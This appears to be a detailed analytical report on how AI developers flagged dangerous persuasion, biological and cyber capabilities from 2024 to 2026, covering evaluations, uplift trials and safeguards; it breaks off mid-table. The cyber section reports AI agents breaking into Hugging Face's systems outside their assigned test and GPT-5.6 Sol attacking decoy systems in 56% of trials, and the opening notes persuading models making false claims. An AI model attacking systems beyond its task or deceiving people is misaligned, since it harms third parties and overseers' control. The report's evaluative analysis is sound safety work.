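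Google DeepMind had a manipulation CCL in place before the experiments began in October 2025, so a missing threshold cannot explain its case. The experiments included its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. But the CCL depends on severe harm in high-stakes settings, and the experiments used policy opinions and a £1 bonus. The models were also instructed to persuade by providing information, which is different from manipulation, although the false claims make the distinction less clear. A model could therefore outperform every human persuader in the study without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

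Persuasion's absence from the later flags is therefore poor evidence that the ability stalled. The follow-up survey came a median of ten months after the first two experiments, so the models beat the debaters around November 2025, about seven months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The models may have been able to do so earlier. One of the six in the study was a version of GPT-4o, whose text OpenAI had rated borderline Medium in 2024, and the researchers prompted the models with a strategy that earlier work had found most effective.

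## The first biological flags, September 2024 to August 2025

Biology was the first domain in which developers applied the strong safeguards that their frameworks reserve for dangerous models. Anthropic applied them in May 2025 and OpenAI in July, and Google DeepMind announced a more tentative alert in August. All three flags were precautionary, and no developer claimed to have shown that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

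| Date | Model | Announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | Medium for CBRN |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | Below High, but close to it |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | ASL-3 safeguards, because Anthropic could not rule out the need for them |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Treated as High |
| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | May have reached an alert threshold |
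| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Treated as High, mainly to prepare for later versions |

### From helping experts to helping novices

In September 2024, OpenAI rated o1-preview, its first reasoning model, Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. It had rated GPT-4o Low a month earlier. Medium is the level for models that can help experts rather than novices.

By early 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic expected their models to reach the next level soon. In its system card for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that compiles reports from the web, OpenAI wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its ordinary ASL-2 safeguards, but noted that the model had improved on proxy tasks for biological weapons and that later models might soon approach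 or cross the threshold.

OpenAI repeated its warning on 16 April in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, two stronger reasoning models that it rated below High in every domain. OpenAI found that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered this risk limited because such experts already know a lot, but thought it might be an early sign of what later models could do.

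o3 outperformed experts in some of OpenAI's comparisons but not others. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, o3 beat the 80th-percentile PhD scientist (63%) but not the experts' consensus score (80%). On open-ended questions about errors in published protocols, every model fell short of the consensus score (54%). Only a version of o3 with web access and no refusals beat the median expert (42%), by one point. Three months later, OpenAI made further efforts to exclude answers the model could have found online and lowered that result, leaving every model below the median expert.

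OpenAI later adopted the consensus scores as its indicative thresholds on these two tests. If it had instead used the 80th-percentile expert's score for the tacit-knowledge test, as it does for TroubleshootingBench, o3 would have been above the threshold.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known biological test of this period was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio designed to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks about the method or what went wrong. Ho and Berg (2025) write in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, that SecureBio wanted practically relevant questions that a web search could not answer. Many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge. The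 full benchmark has 279 questions, 172 of them with images, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

In the harder version of the test, each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false one. Virologists answering questions in their own areas of expertise, with internet access, averaged 22.1%. By summer 2025, leading models were scoring about 42%.

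OpenAI first used an easier version of the test, with 350 questions that each had a single correct answer. Humans averaged 40% on that version, and even GPT-4o did better. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low for CBRN, so it evidently didn't consider an above-expert score on this test enough even for a Medium rating. OpenAI switched to the harder version for GPT-5 on SecureBio's recommendation.

A score nearly twice that of specialists may be less alarming than it sounds, because the specialists missed more than three-quarters of the questions in their own fields. Questions that hard probably reward recall of obscure details as well as sound judgement. A virologist who can't answer one at a desk may still solve the problem in the laboratory by trial and error, and a novice with the right answer still has to carry it out.

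Anthropic and Epoch AI disagreed about whether the test was saturated. Anthropic thought it was, because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeded the human baseline, so a score could no longer rule out danger. Epoch AI's Ho and Berg thought it was the only common biology benchmark not largely saturated, since models were still far from a perfect score. Scores did continue to rise, and *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model 57.4%. But by May 2025 the test was little use for deciding whether a new model needed stronger safeguards than the last one.

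### Anthropic activates ASL-3

Anthropic must apply a higher level of safeguards to any model that reaches a capability threshold or that it has not yet shown to be far enough below one. The relevant threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Anthropic measures this help against the tools available in 2023.

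Most of Anthropic's tests were what it calls rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold. Rule-in tests, which can show that a model has crossed one, are harder to run and usually involve human participants. Anthropic could rule out the ASL-3 threshold for Claude Sonnet 4 but not for the more capable Claude Opus 4. It therefore released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025 and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

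Its most direct evidence was an uplift trial, in which participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy with biosecurity staff, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
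| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

This is a much larger gain than OpenAI and RAND found with 2023 models, although the tasks and scoring differed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 1.53 under the same rubric. Every participant's plan, including those written with Opus 4, contained critical failures.

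Anthropic's threat analysis had put the limit of acceptable risk at a ratio of 2.8. Opus 4 was below that limit, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. This caution was justified because the groups were so small. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, a difference that could easily arise by chance, the same score for Opus 4 users would have given a ratio of 2.8.

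Anthropic also set a threshold for significant additional risk, at a ratio of 5 or a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg point out that five times the control score would be 125%, and that Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores. If raw uplift means the difference between the two groups, an uplift of 0.8 would require a score of 105%. If scores could not exceed 100%, no model could have reached this threshold on either measure, so the trial could only have reassured Anthropic or left it uncertain.

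Two other assessments added to Anthropic's concern. Deloitte's specialists spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk at some stages of developing a weapon, though it still made errors that would have caused many users to fail. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic took a score below 50% to mean that a model had not reached the threshold and a score above 80% to mean that it had. Given five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, compared with 55% and 63.5% for Sonnet 4.

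Other results suggested less risk. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and below the 27 that would have concerned Anthropic. Anthropic considered this test unreliable because the scores depended on human graders.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to apply the stronger safeguards to its next most advanced model, which became Opus 4, before it knew whether that model would need them. It wanted to be ready before the safeguards became necessary, and to start improving them. The date of the flag therefore partly reflects Anthropic's preparations. Its tests still influenced which models it flagged, since it released Sonnet 4 without the extra protection. However, the trial used an early and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4, so it may have exaggerated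 the gap between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous content. Anthropic particularly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

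In practice, ASL-3 was a biological flag. The threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but at first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own, and the US government agency that tested Claude for nuclear and radiological risks shared only high-level results.

Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. They were still in place in September 2025.

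### OpenAI's first High ratings

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, OpenAI gave notice that upcoming models would reach High. It still placed o3 below that level, but had already applied early versions of the planned safeguards to o3 and other models.

On 17 July OpenAI treated a model as High in biology for the first time: ChatGPT agent, which can search the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It flagged the agent because earlier models were already close to the threshold and the agent was slightly better. OpenAI reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but could together take a model across the threshold. A developer that compares each model only with the one before could therefore miss a crossing.

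The agent improved only slightly on earlier models in the standard tests. It did no better than they did on virology troubleshooting. It had the best score on the published-protocol questions, but was still below the median expert. It did better mainly on tasks that required finding and combining many sources.

SecureBio gave the agent ten questions that required extensive literature searches, taken from a very difficult test called World-Class Biology. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the agent. On 15 hard virology questions chosen the same way, the agent failed as o3 had. SecureBio's virologists were more concerned by the agent's ability to find obscure publications and to handle background research, experimental design and protocols in a single request.

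OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to test a version without refusals for three to five hours each. They thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model's errors could set back even someone with some experience by months. The experts were most worried about a resourceful, persistent novice. Their findings are stronger evidence that the agent could help trained people than that it could help novices, the group used to define the High threshold.

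Fortune nevertheless reported that the rating meant the model could meaningfully help novices. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, more accurately wrote in *Risky Business* that the rating reflected a precautionary approach and a belief that there was a risk that it could.

Three weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High. It said it did so "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates, and that GPT-5 was still on the verge of High capability. SecureBio had found GPT-5's reasoning version about as capable as o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in April.

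| SecureBio test | GPT-5 | o3 | Human experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not reported |

Refusals were rare or absent on these tests, so they do not explain the similarity. A version of GPT-5 without refusals scored slightly lower on the virology test, at 37.7%. OpenAI's own results were similar. GPT-5 beat o3 by one percentage point on TroubleshootingBench, while o3 was still the best model on the tacit-knowledge test.

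GPT-5 and o3 were probably on the same side of OpenAI's High threshold. If both were above it, OpenAI's models crossed the threshold by April 2025, before Anthropic activated ASL-3. OpenAI's explanation fits better with both being below it, as OpenAI had rated o3. Either way, we can learn almost nothing from the GPT-5 flag about when a model acquired the ability. The ChatGPT agent flag is a little more informative, because the agent could combine sources in ways that o3 could not.

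### Google DeepMind's alert

Google DeepMind's first biological alert concerned Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer reasoning about difficult problems. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company had carried out a full review under its safety framework because the model showed "exceptional differences" from earlier ones. The review found that Deep Think may have reached the "early warning alert threshold" for the company's first CBRN level, which covers significant help to attackers with few resources.

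This claim was weaker than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because it concerned only the alert threshold, and Google later concluded that the model was below the critical level. The concern was the model's technical knowledge.

The three companies raised these flags within eleven weeks of one another, but their assessments were not independent, so the close timing may not mean that their models became dangerous at about the same time. Developers shared the Virology Capabilities Test through the Frontier Model Forum, and SecureBio contributed to the assessments of both Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI had also decided to prepare safeguards before they had firm evidence.

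A model without a flag could be as capable as one with a flag. SecureBio gave the text-only virology questions to Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It scored 45.8%, almost the same as GPT-5's 46.0%. In June, Ho and Berg had found no published information about whether xAI tested its models for biological risk.

### The case against the tests

Ho and Berg published their criticism on 13 June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3. They found that question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological assessments, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Like Google, they thought a low score on such a test was more informative than a high one. The developers also published too little about most of their other tests for outsiders to judge those tests.

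The main gap was hands-on skill. Multiple-choice questions can test tacit knowledge that can be written down, such as which step of a protocol usually fails, but not skills that come only from handling equipment and materials. Anthropic's trial didn't test those skills either, because its participants only wrote plans. An attacker would also need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention.

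Ho and Berg did not consider these objections decisive. Virologists discussing the risks of synthetic viruses do not seem to treat manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. Ho and Berg concluded that existing tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that they made the danger plausible enough that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3.

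Most developers had little evidence from human participants. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July and credited only Anthropic with a trial. OpenAI had run trials in 2024, but with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were far weaker than the models it was now flagging.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published on 5 September, replied to sceptics. In 2024 the company had run a pilot in which eight participants followed basic biology protocols in a real laboratory, some with Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence that Claude helped. However, everyone did surprisingly well, which the company took as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people thought.

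The pilot is weak evidence for either side. If the internet-only group already did well, Claude had little room to improve on it. Success with basic protocols also may not carry over to the difficult work a weapon would require. Anthropic acknowledged that the study was very small, and it was co-sponsoring a larger one.

Both companies accepted that their tests could not settle the question, but argued that a biological attack could be so severe that they should not wait for proof. OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, but did not think it acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack occurred before choosing its safeguards. The potential severity of an attack is a good reason to add safeguards early, provided that their drawbacks are modest. Some of those drawbacks affected legitimate researchers. Anthropic expected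 its classifiers to block some harmless requests, and OpenAI withheld detailed laboratory troubleshooting from the general public while it worked on access for vetted institutions.

Neither company had yet shown that a current model could make a novice more successful at hands-on laboratory work. Results from the first large trial to test this came out only in 2026.

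## Cyber capability from first alerts to the Critical level, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI flagged biology well before cyber, but Google DeepMind flagged cyber first. DeepMind's first alert of 2025 concerned cyberattacks and came about three months before its first biological alert. OpenAI flagged cyber later than DeepMind but went further in September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber. It had never given any model that rating in any domain before.

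### Google DeepMind's early alert

Google published the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April and promised a report on dangerous capabilities soon. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert found the card meagre and worrisome. The 9 May version included the results and showed that the model had reached an alert threshold for cyber but not for biology. The cyber alert therefore probably became public between those dates, before Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May. Google's first biological alert followed on 1 August in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which also confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the first Google model to reach the cyber alert.

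The alert concerned a critical capability level (CCL) called Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reached this level if it could cut the cost of a high-impact attack, such as one on critical national infrastructure, to a tenth or less of what it would be with the AI tools of 2024. Google sets its alerts well below the CCLs. If a model stays under an alert, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the CCL. After Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google could no longer assume this. It thought a revision within the next few months might reach the CCL, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

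Google used two sets of tests. One was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must hack into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The other was a new set covering four skills used in real attacks: researching a target, writing attack software, using existing tools and staying hidden. The easy challenges were at the level of a college student, the medium ones at the level of a graduate student, and the hard ones at the level of an experienced professional.

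| Challenges solved | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025 version) | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capture-the-flag, easy | 75 of 76 | 73 of 76 |
| Capture-the-flag, medium | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Capture-the-flag, hard | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Attack skills, easy | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Attack skills, medium | 11 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Attack skills, hard | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

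Google used the capture-the-flag results only to judge whether a model could carry out whole attacks alone. Cyber Uplift Level 1 concerns help to human attackers, so the alert depended on the second set. OpenAI's cyber assessment of GPT-4o a year earlier had no comparable measure.

Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the CCL because it still failed most of the hard challenges, which Google considered representative of real attacks. The card does not give the score that triggered the alert, so outsiders can't tell how far below the CCL the alert was set. In biology, Google relied partly on experts' judgement of whether the model could get an attacker past the main bottlenecks. If Google set its cyber alert further below the CCL than its biological one, the cyber alert would have come first even if the models were equally close to both CCLs.

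Later models also reached the cyber alert but not the CCL. Deep Think did so in August 2025, followed by Gemini 3 Pro. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger cyber skills than Gemini 3 Pro but the same overall result, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which quotes Google's card. Google had warned that a model might reach the CCL within months, but by its own assessment none had by then.

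But the CCL had also changed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published that February, gives a newer definition, which requires a model to help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". It does not include the tenfold cut in cost. A finding of "not reached" in 2026 therefore does not mean quite the same as it did in spring 2025.

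### OpenAI's first High rating

According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers' cyber thresholds describe either a model that enables people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks or one that carries out whole attacks by itself. Nearly every developer treats the ability to find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers do not yet know about, as a major step. Several thresholds also require the model to succeed against well-protected targets, though developers have not agreed on what counts as well protected.

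On OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The later model was specialised for long programming tasks, so part of the increase probably came from that rather than from three months of general progress. This makes little difference to the danger, because an attacker would choose the model that was better at hacking.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cyber capability for the first time. It did so as a precaution, as it had with its biological flags in 2025. OpenAI also placed later models at High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra.

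By September, OpenAI had retired both automated tests it used to assess High capability in cyber, because models had saturated them. The tests were the capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, which uses publicly catalogued flaws. Saturation was widespread. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

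Those older tests also mostly covered isolated tasks. A real intrusion is a long chain of steps, and failure at any of them can end it. The UK AI Security Institute therefore uses a simulated network that takes 32 steps to attack. If a model gets one attempt at each step and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing the whole attack is *p*³². That is about 19% when each step is 95% reliable and about 72% when each is 99% reliable. A small improvement on individual tasks can therefore produce a large improvement on whole attacks, which a developer that tests only individual tasks may not expect.

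Real models can also try again after a failure if they notice that their approach isn't working. GPT-4o rarely did this in 2024. In a July 2025 article listed on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, the company and its testing partner Pattern Labs reported that Claude Opus 4 was markedly better at changing its approach. They also reported that it was better at finding flaws and carrying out multi-step attacks, and that it consistently succeeded where earlier models had failed.

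### Attacks on real systems

The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used advanced AI agents at many stages of cyberattacks. This shows that capable attackers find the models useful, but not how much the models added, since these groups could carry out serious attacks before they had AI.

An accident during testing in July 2026 is better evidence of what models can do. OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and was not a target in the test. OpenAI had not yet rated any model above High, and it says Astra was not involved. Models below Critical could evidently break into a real company's systems, although one incident does not show how often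 they would succeed.

OpenAI then built a test with decoy targets to see whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of completing a very hard assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. This difference reflects the models' inclinations rather than their skill, since Astra was the stronger hacker in the rest of OpenAI's tests.

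### The evidence for Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks, at every level of severity and without human help.
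- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

A hardened system has extra defences that make its flaws difficult to exploit.

OpenAI began with standard benchmarks. In ExploitBench, a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. Part of that score may have come from memory, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled another published flaw and used that one instead.

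OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra gained the ability to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while writing far less text. It also found and used two zero-days. Astra could not have remembered flaws that nobody had reported, so this result is stronger evidence of its ability than the perfect score.

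Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on two tests that relied less on published flaws. SRE-Bench requires a model to work out how programs function without seeing their source code. It contains 262 files compiled from 19 privately written programs. With four attempts at each file, Astra fully solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. The other test, Sandbox Bench, uses the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally to run code, read files and control network traffic. All but one of its 22 challenges involve zero-days. Astra solved 10 and Sol one.

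OpenAI's most direct evidence came from testing Astra against a widely used browser and an operating system kernel (the core program that controls the machine). OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, working copies of the software and ordinary research tools. Astra also had web access and could divide the work among up to 64 subagents (additional copies that it directed). The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer Astra away from dead ends.

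In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several previously unknown flaws and combine them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a file. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version. It succeeded after another 12 hours.

In the operating-system test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to build an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI reported the flaws to the makers of both products and withheld the products' names.

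This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for its biological flags, which relied on proxies such as troubleshooting questions. In cyber, OpenAI could give the model a copy of a real target and see whether the attack worked.

The evidence still does not meet the threshold's full wording. The first condition requires success against "many" critical systems, but OpenAI described only two such tests in detail, both successful. It did not say how many other targets Astra had tried, so we don't know its overall success rate. Astra also had the source code, which outsiders usually lack for commercial software, and the kernel attack would work only for someone who already had access to the machine. Irregular, a company that tested Astra separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

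OpenAI's published tests mainly address the first condition. Breaking out of a browser is one part of an intrusion, and the company did not describe a test of its own in which Astra planned and completed an entire attack on a hardened organisation. Either condition is enough, though, and the zero-days in V8 and Sandbox Bench suggest that Astra's success against the browser and the kernel did not depend on a lucky choice of targets. Whether that amounts to "many" systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI's judgement seems reasonable.

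The date of this flag is also more informative than the date of OpenAI's biological flag for GPT-5, which performed about as well as its predecessor. Astra was far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests, and OpenAI raised its concern within days of the evaluations that prompted it, while the model was still in development. If Astra did cross the threshold, it probably did so not long before August 2026. But OpenAI did not report giving Sol the browser and kernel tests, and Sol might have succeeded at one of them with the same time and subagents as Astra.

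Because of the rating, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and it at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, and its cyber finding was more tentative. In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google says it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is "approaching" Cyber Uplift Level 1. It made the same statement about its first biological CCL. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on system cards in his newsletter thezvi, quotes the cyber finding in *Gemini 4 Argon* and describes the model as clearly much stronger than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

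The wording combines "cannot rule out" with "approaching", which developers usually use separately. Google said only that Argon might be getting close to the level, not that it might already have reached it. This is hard to distinguish from the spring 2025 alert, which also meant that a model might soon reach the CCL. Taken literally, Google's assessment had changed very little in seventeen months, even though its models had improved a great deal.

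Argon can find, confirm and fix serious software flaws without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Google says Argon also found a critical flaw that other frontier models had missed in a program used by hospitals around the world. Google has not named the program. On CWE-bench, a test of repairing security flaws, Argon scored 68% and tied for first place. Its results for finding flaws came from internal tests. In one, the security company Wiz had Argon probe live web systems without their source code, and it outperformed 3.8 Flash Cyber, an earlier Google model for security work.

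These results show useful skill, but they do not measure how much Argon would reduce the cost of a major attack. Repairing a flaw is also a different task from exploiting it, although both require understanding the flaw.

Google released Argon more cautiously than its finding would suggest. It first gave the model to selected cyber defenders, who, like Google's own teams, received a version without cyber guardrails. Paying customers and the general public had to wait while Google adjusted the safeguards. OpenAI had staged access to Astra's cyber abilities in much the same way, but after a far more serious finding.

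### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold that triggers a set level of safeguards, as its thresholds for biological weapons do. Its framework, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, describes the danger as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated and destructive attacks, for example by finding zero-days or directing large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic can therefore restrict a model's cyber abilities without announcing that the model has reached a threshold.

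Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 because of its cyber abilities. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the rollout of the Mythos models became a point of contention with the US government, amid concern that military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere might misuse them. A timeline of formal flags would leave out Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic treated its cyber abilities as dangerous months before OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

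Anthropic later began releasing the same underlying model under two names, Mythos and Fable. Mythos has looser safeguards than Fable, mainly in biology and cyber. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, sends some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to thezvi's review of the system card.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached Tier 2 in the company's own cyber assessment. A Tier 2 model could conduct cyber operations "completely and autonomously", develop new attack methods and adapt to keep its access.

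| Model | Level | What the level requires | Developer's finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical | Autonomous zero-day attacks on many hardened critical systems, or new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets | Reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Significant help to people planning high-impact attacks | Cannot rule out that the model is approaching it |
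| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Tier 2 | Fully autonomous operations that develop new methods and adapt to keep access | Not reached |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's findings do not necessarily conflict, because a model could be Critical by OpenAI's definition and still be below Anthropic's Tier 2. OpenAI can rate a model Critical for its ability to find and exploit zero-days, even if the model could not run a whole operation. Tier 2 requires the ability to run the whole operation, including staying inside a network. Argon's level differs from both because a model could reach it just by helping human attackers.

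Public test scores do not show which of the models is more dangerous. Mythos 5.2 nearly saturated ExploitBench, on which Astra had scored 100%, so that test can no longer distinguish them. Mythos 5.2 also solved 341 of the 869 challenges in ExploitGym, or 39%. Some of the challenges are impossible, so it solved more than 39% of the solvable ones. It made substantial progress on CyScenarioBench, which tests longer attacks and is closer to what Tier 2 describes, but did not reach the maximum score.

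thezvi objects that Anthropic did not say what result would have changed its mind. The criticism is fair. The wording of Tier 2 gives outsiders some idea of what Anthropic fears, but not how often a model must succeed, how well protected the target must be, or how long the model must keep its access. OpenAI did not publish a passing score for Critical either, but it did describe working attacks on a real browser and a real operating system, which outsiders can compare with its definition. To show that Mythos 5.2 is below Tier 2, Anthropic would need to describe the operations that the model failed to complete and explain why more time or better tools would not have changed the outcome.

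## The higher biological thresholds in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic flagged biology in 2025 because their models might help people with little training make known weapons. Each company also has a higher biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons and help for experts. In its system card of 3 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber but concluded that it had not reached the higher biological threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher biological threshold either. Google's latest finding, on Gemini 4 Argon, still concerned its first biological level.

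The difference between biology and cyber is partly due to the models' capabilities. Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at hacking but hardly better on most of OpenAI's tests of biological design. The difference also reflects the available evidence, because Astra produced working attacks in cyber, while a biological rating still has to rest on proxies and expert opinion.

### A laboratory trial of novices

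It was still unclear whether models had crossed even the lower threshold. In February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reported the first large trial of novices at the laboratory bench. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 153 participants who were mostly undergraduates and had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

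Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a type of virus used in gene therapy. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols and no training in laboratory technique.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, but so few people finished that the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

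Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of any benefit was about 86%. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 recorded steps. They had more trouble with a task that required the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, because the models often got both wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end, participants with models found them less helpful than they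 had in the second week, while those without had become more convinced that models would have helped.

These results fit the precautionary flags of 2025 fairly well. They do not show that the models of that summer made novices dangerous, but a moderate effect remains possible. They are much weaker evidence about Astra and Mythos 5.2, which came out more than a year after the trial.

### OpenAI's tests for Critical biology

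A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle without human help. OpenAI hypothesises that the important bottlenecks include generating creative ideas and designing new pathogens. Its four current tests cover only design, and in them the model predicts the results of experiments that scientists have already carried out rather than designing a pathogen itself.

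| What the model predicts | Scoring | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
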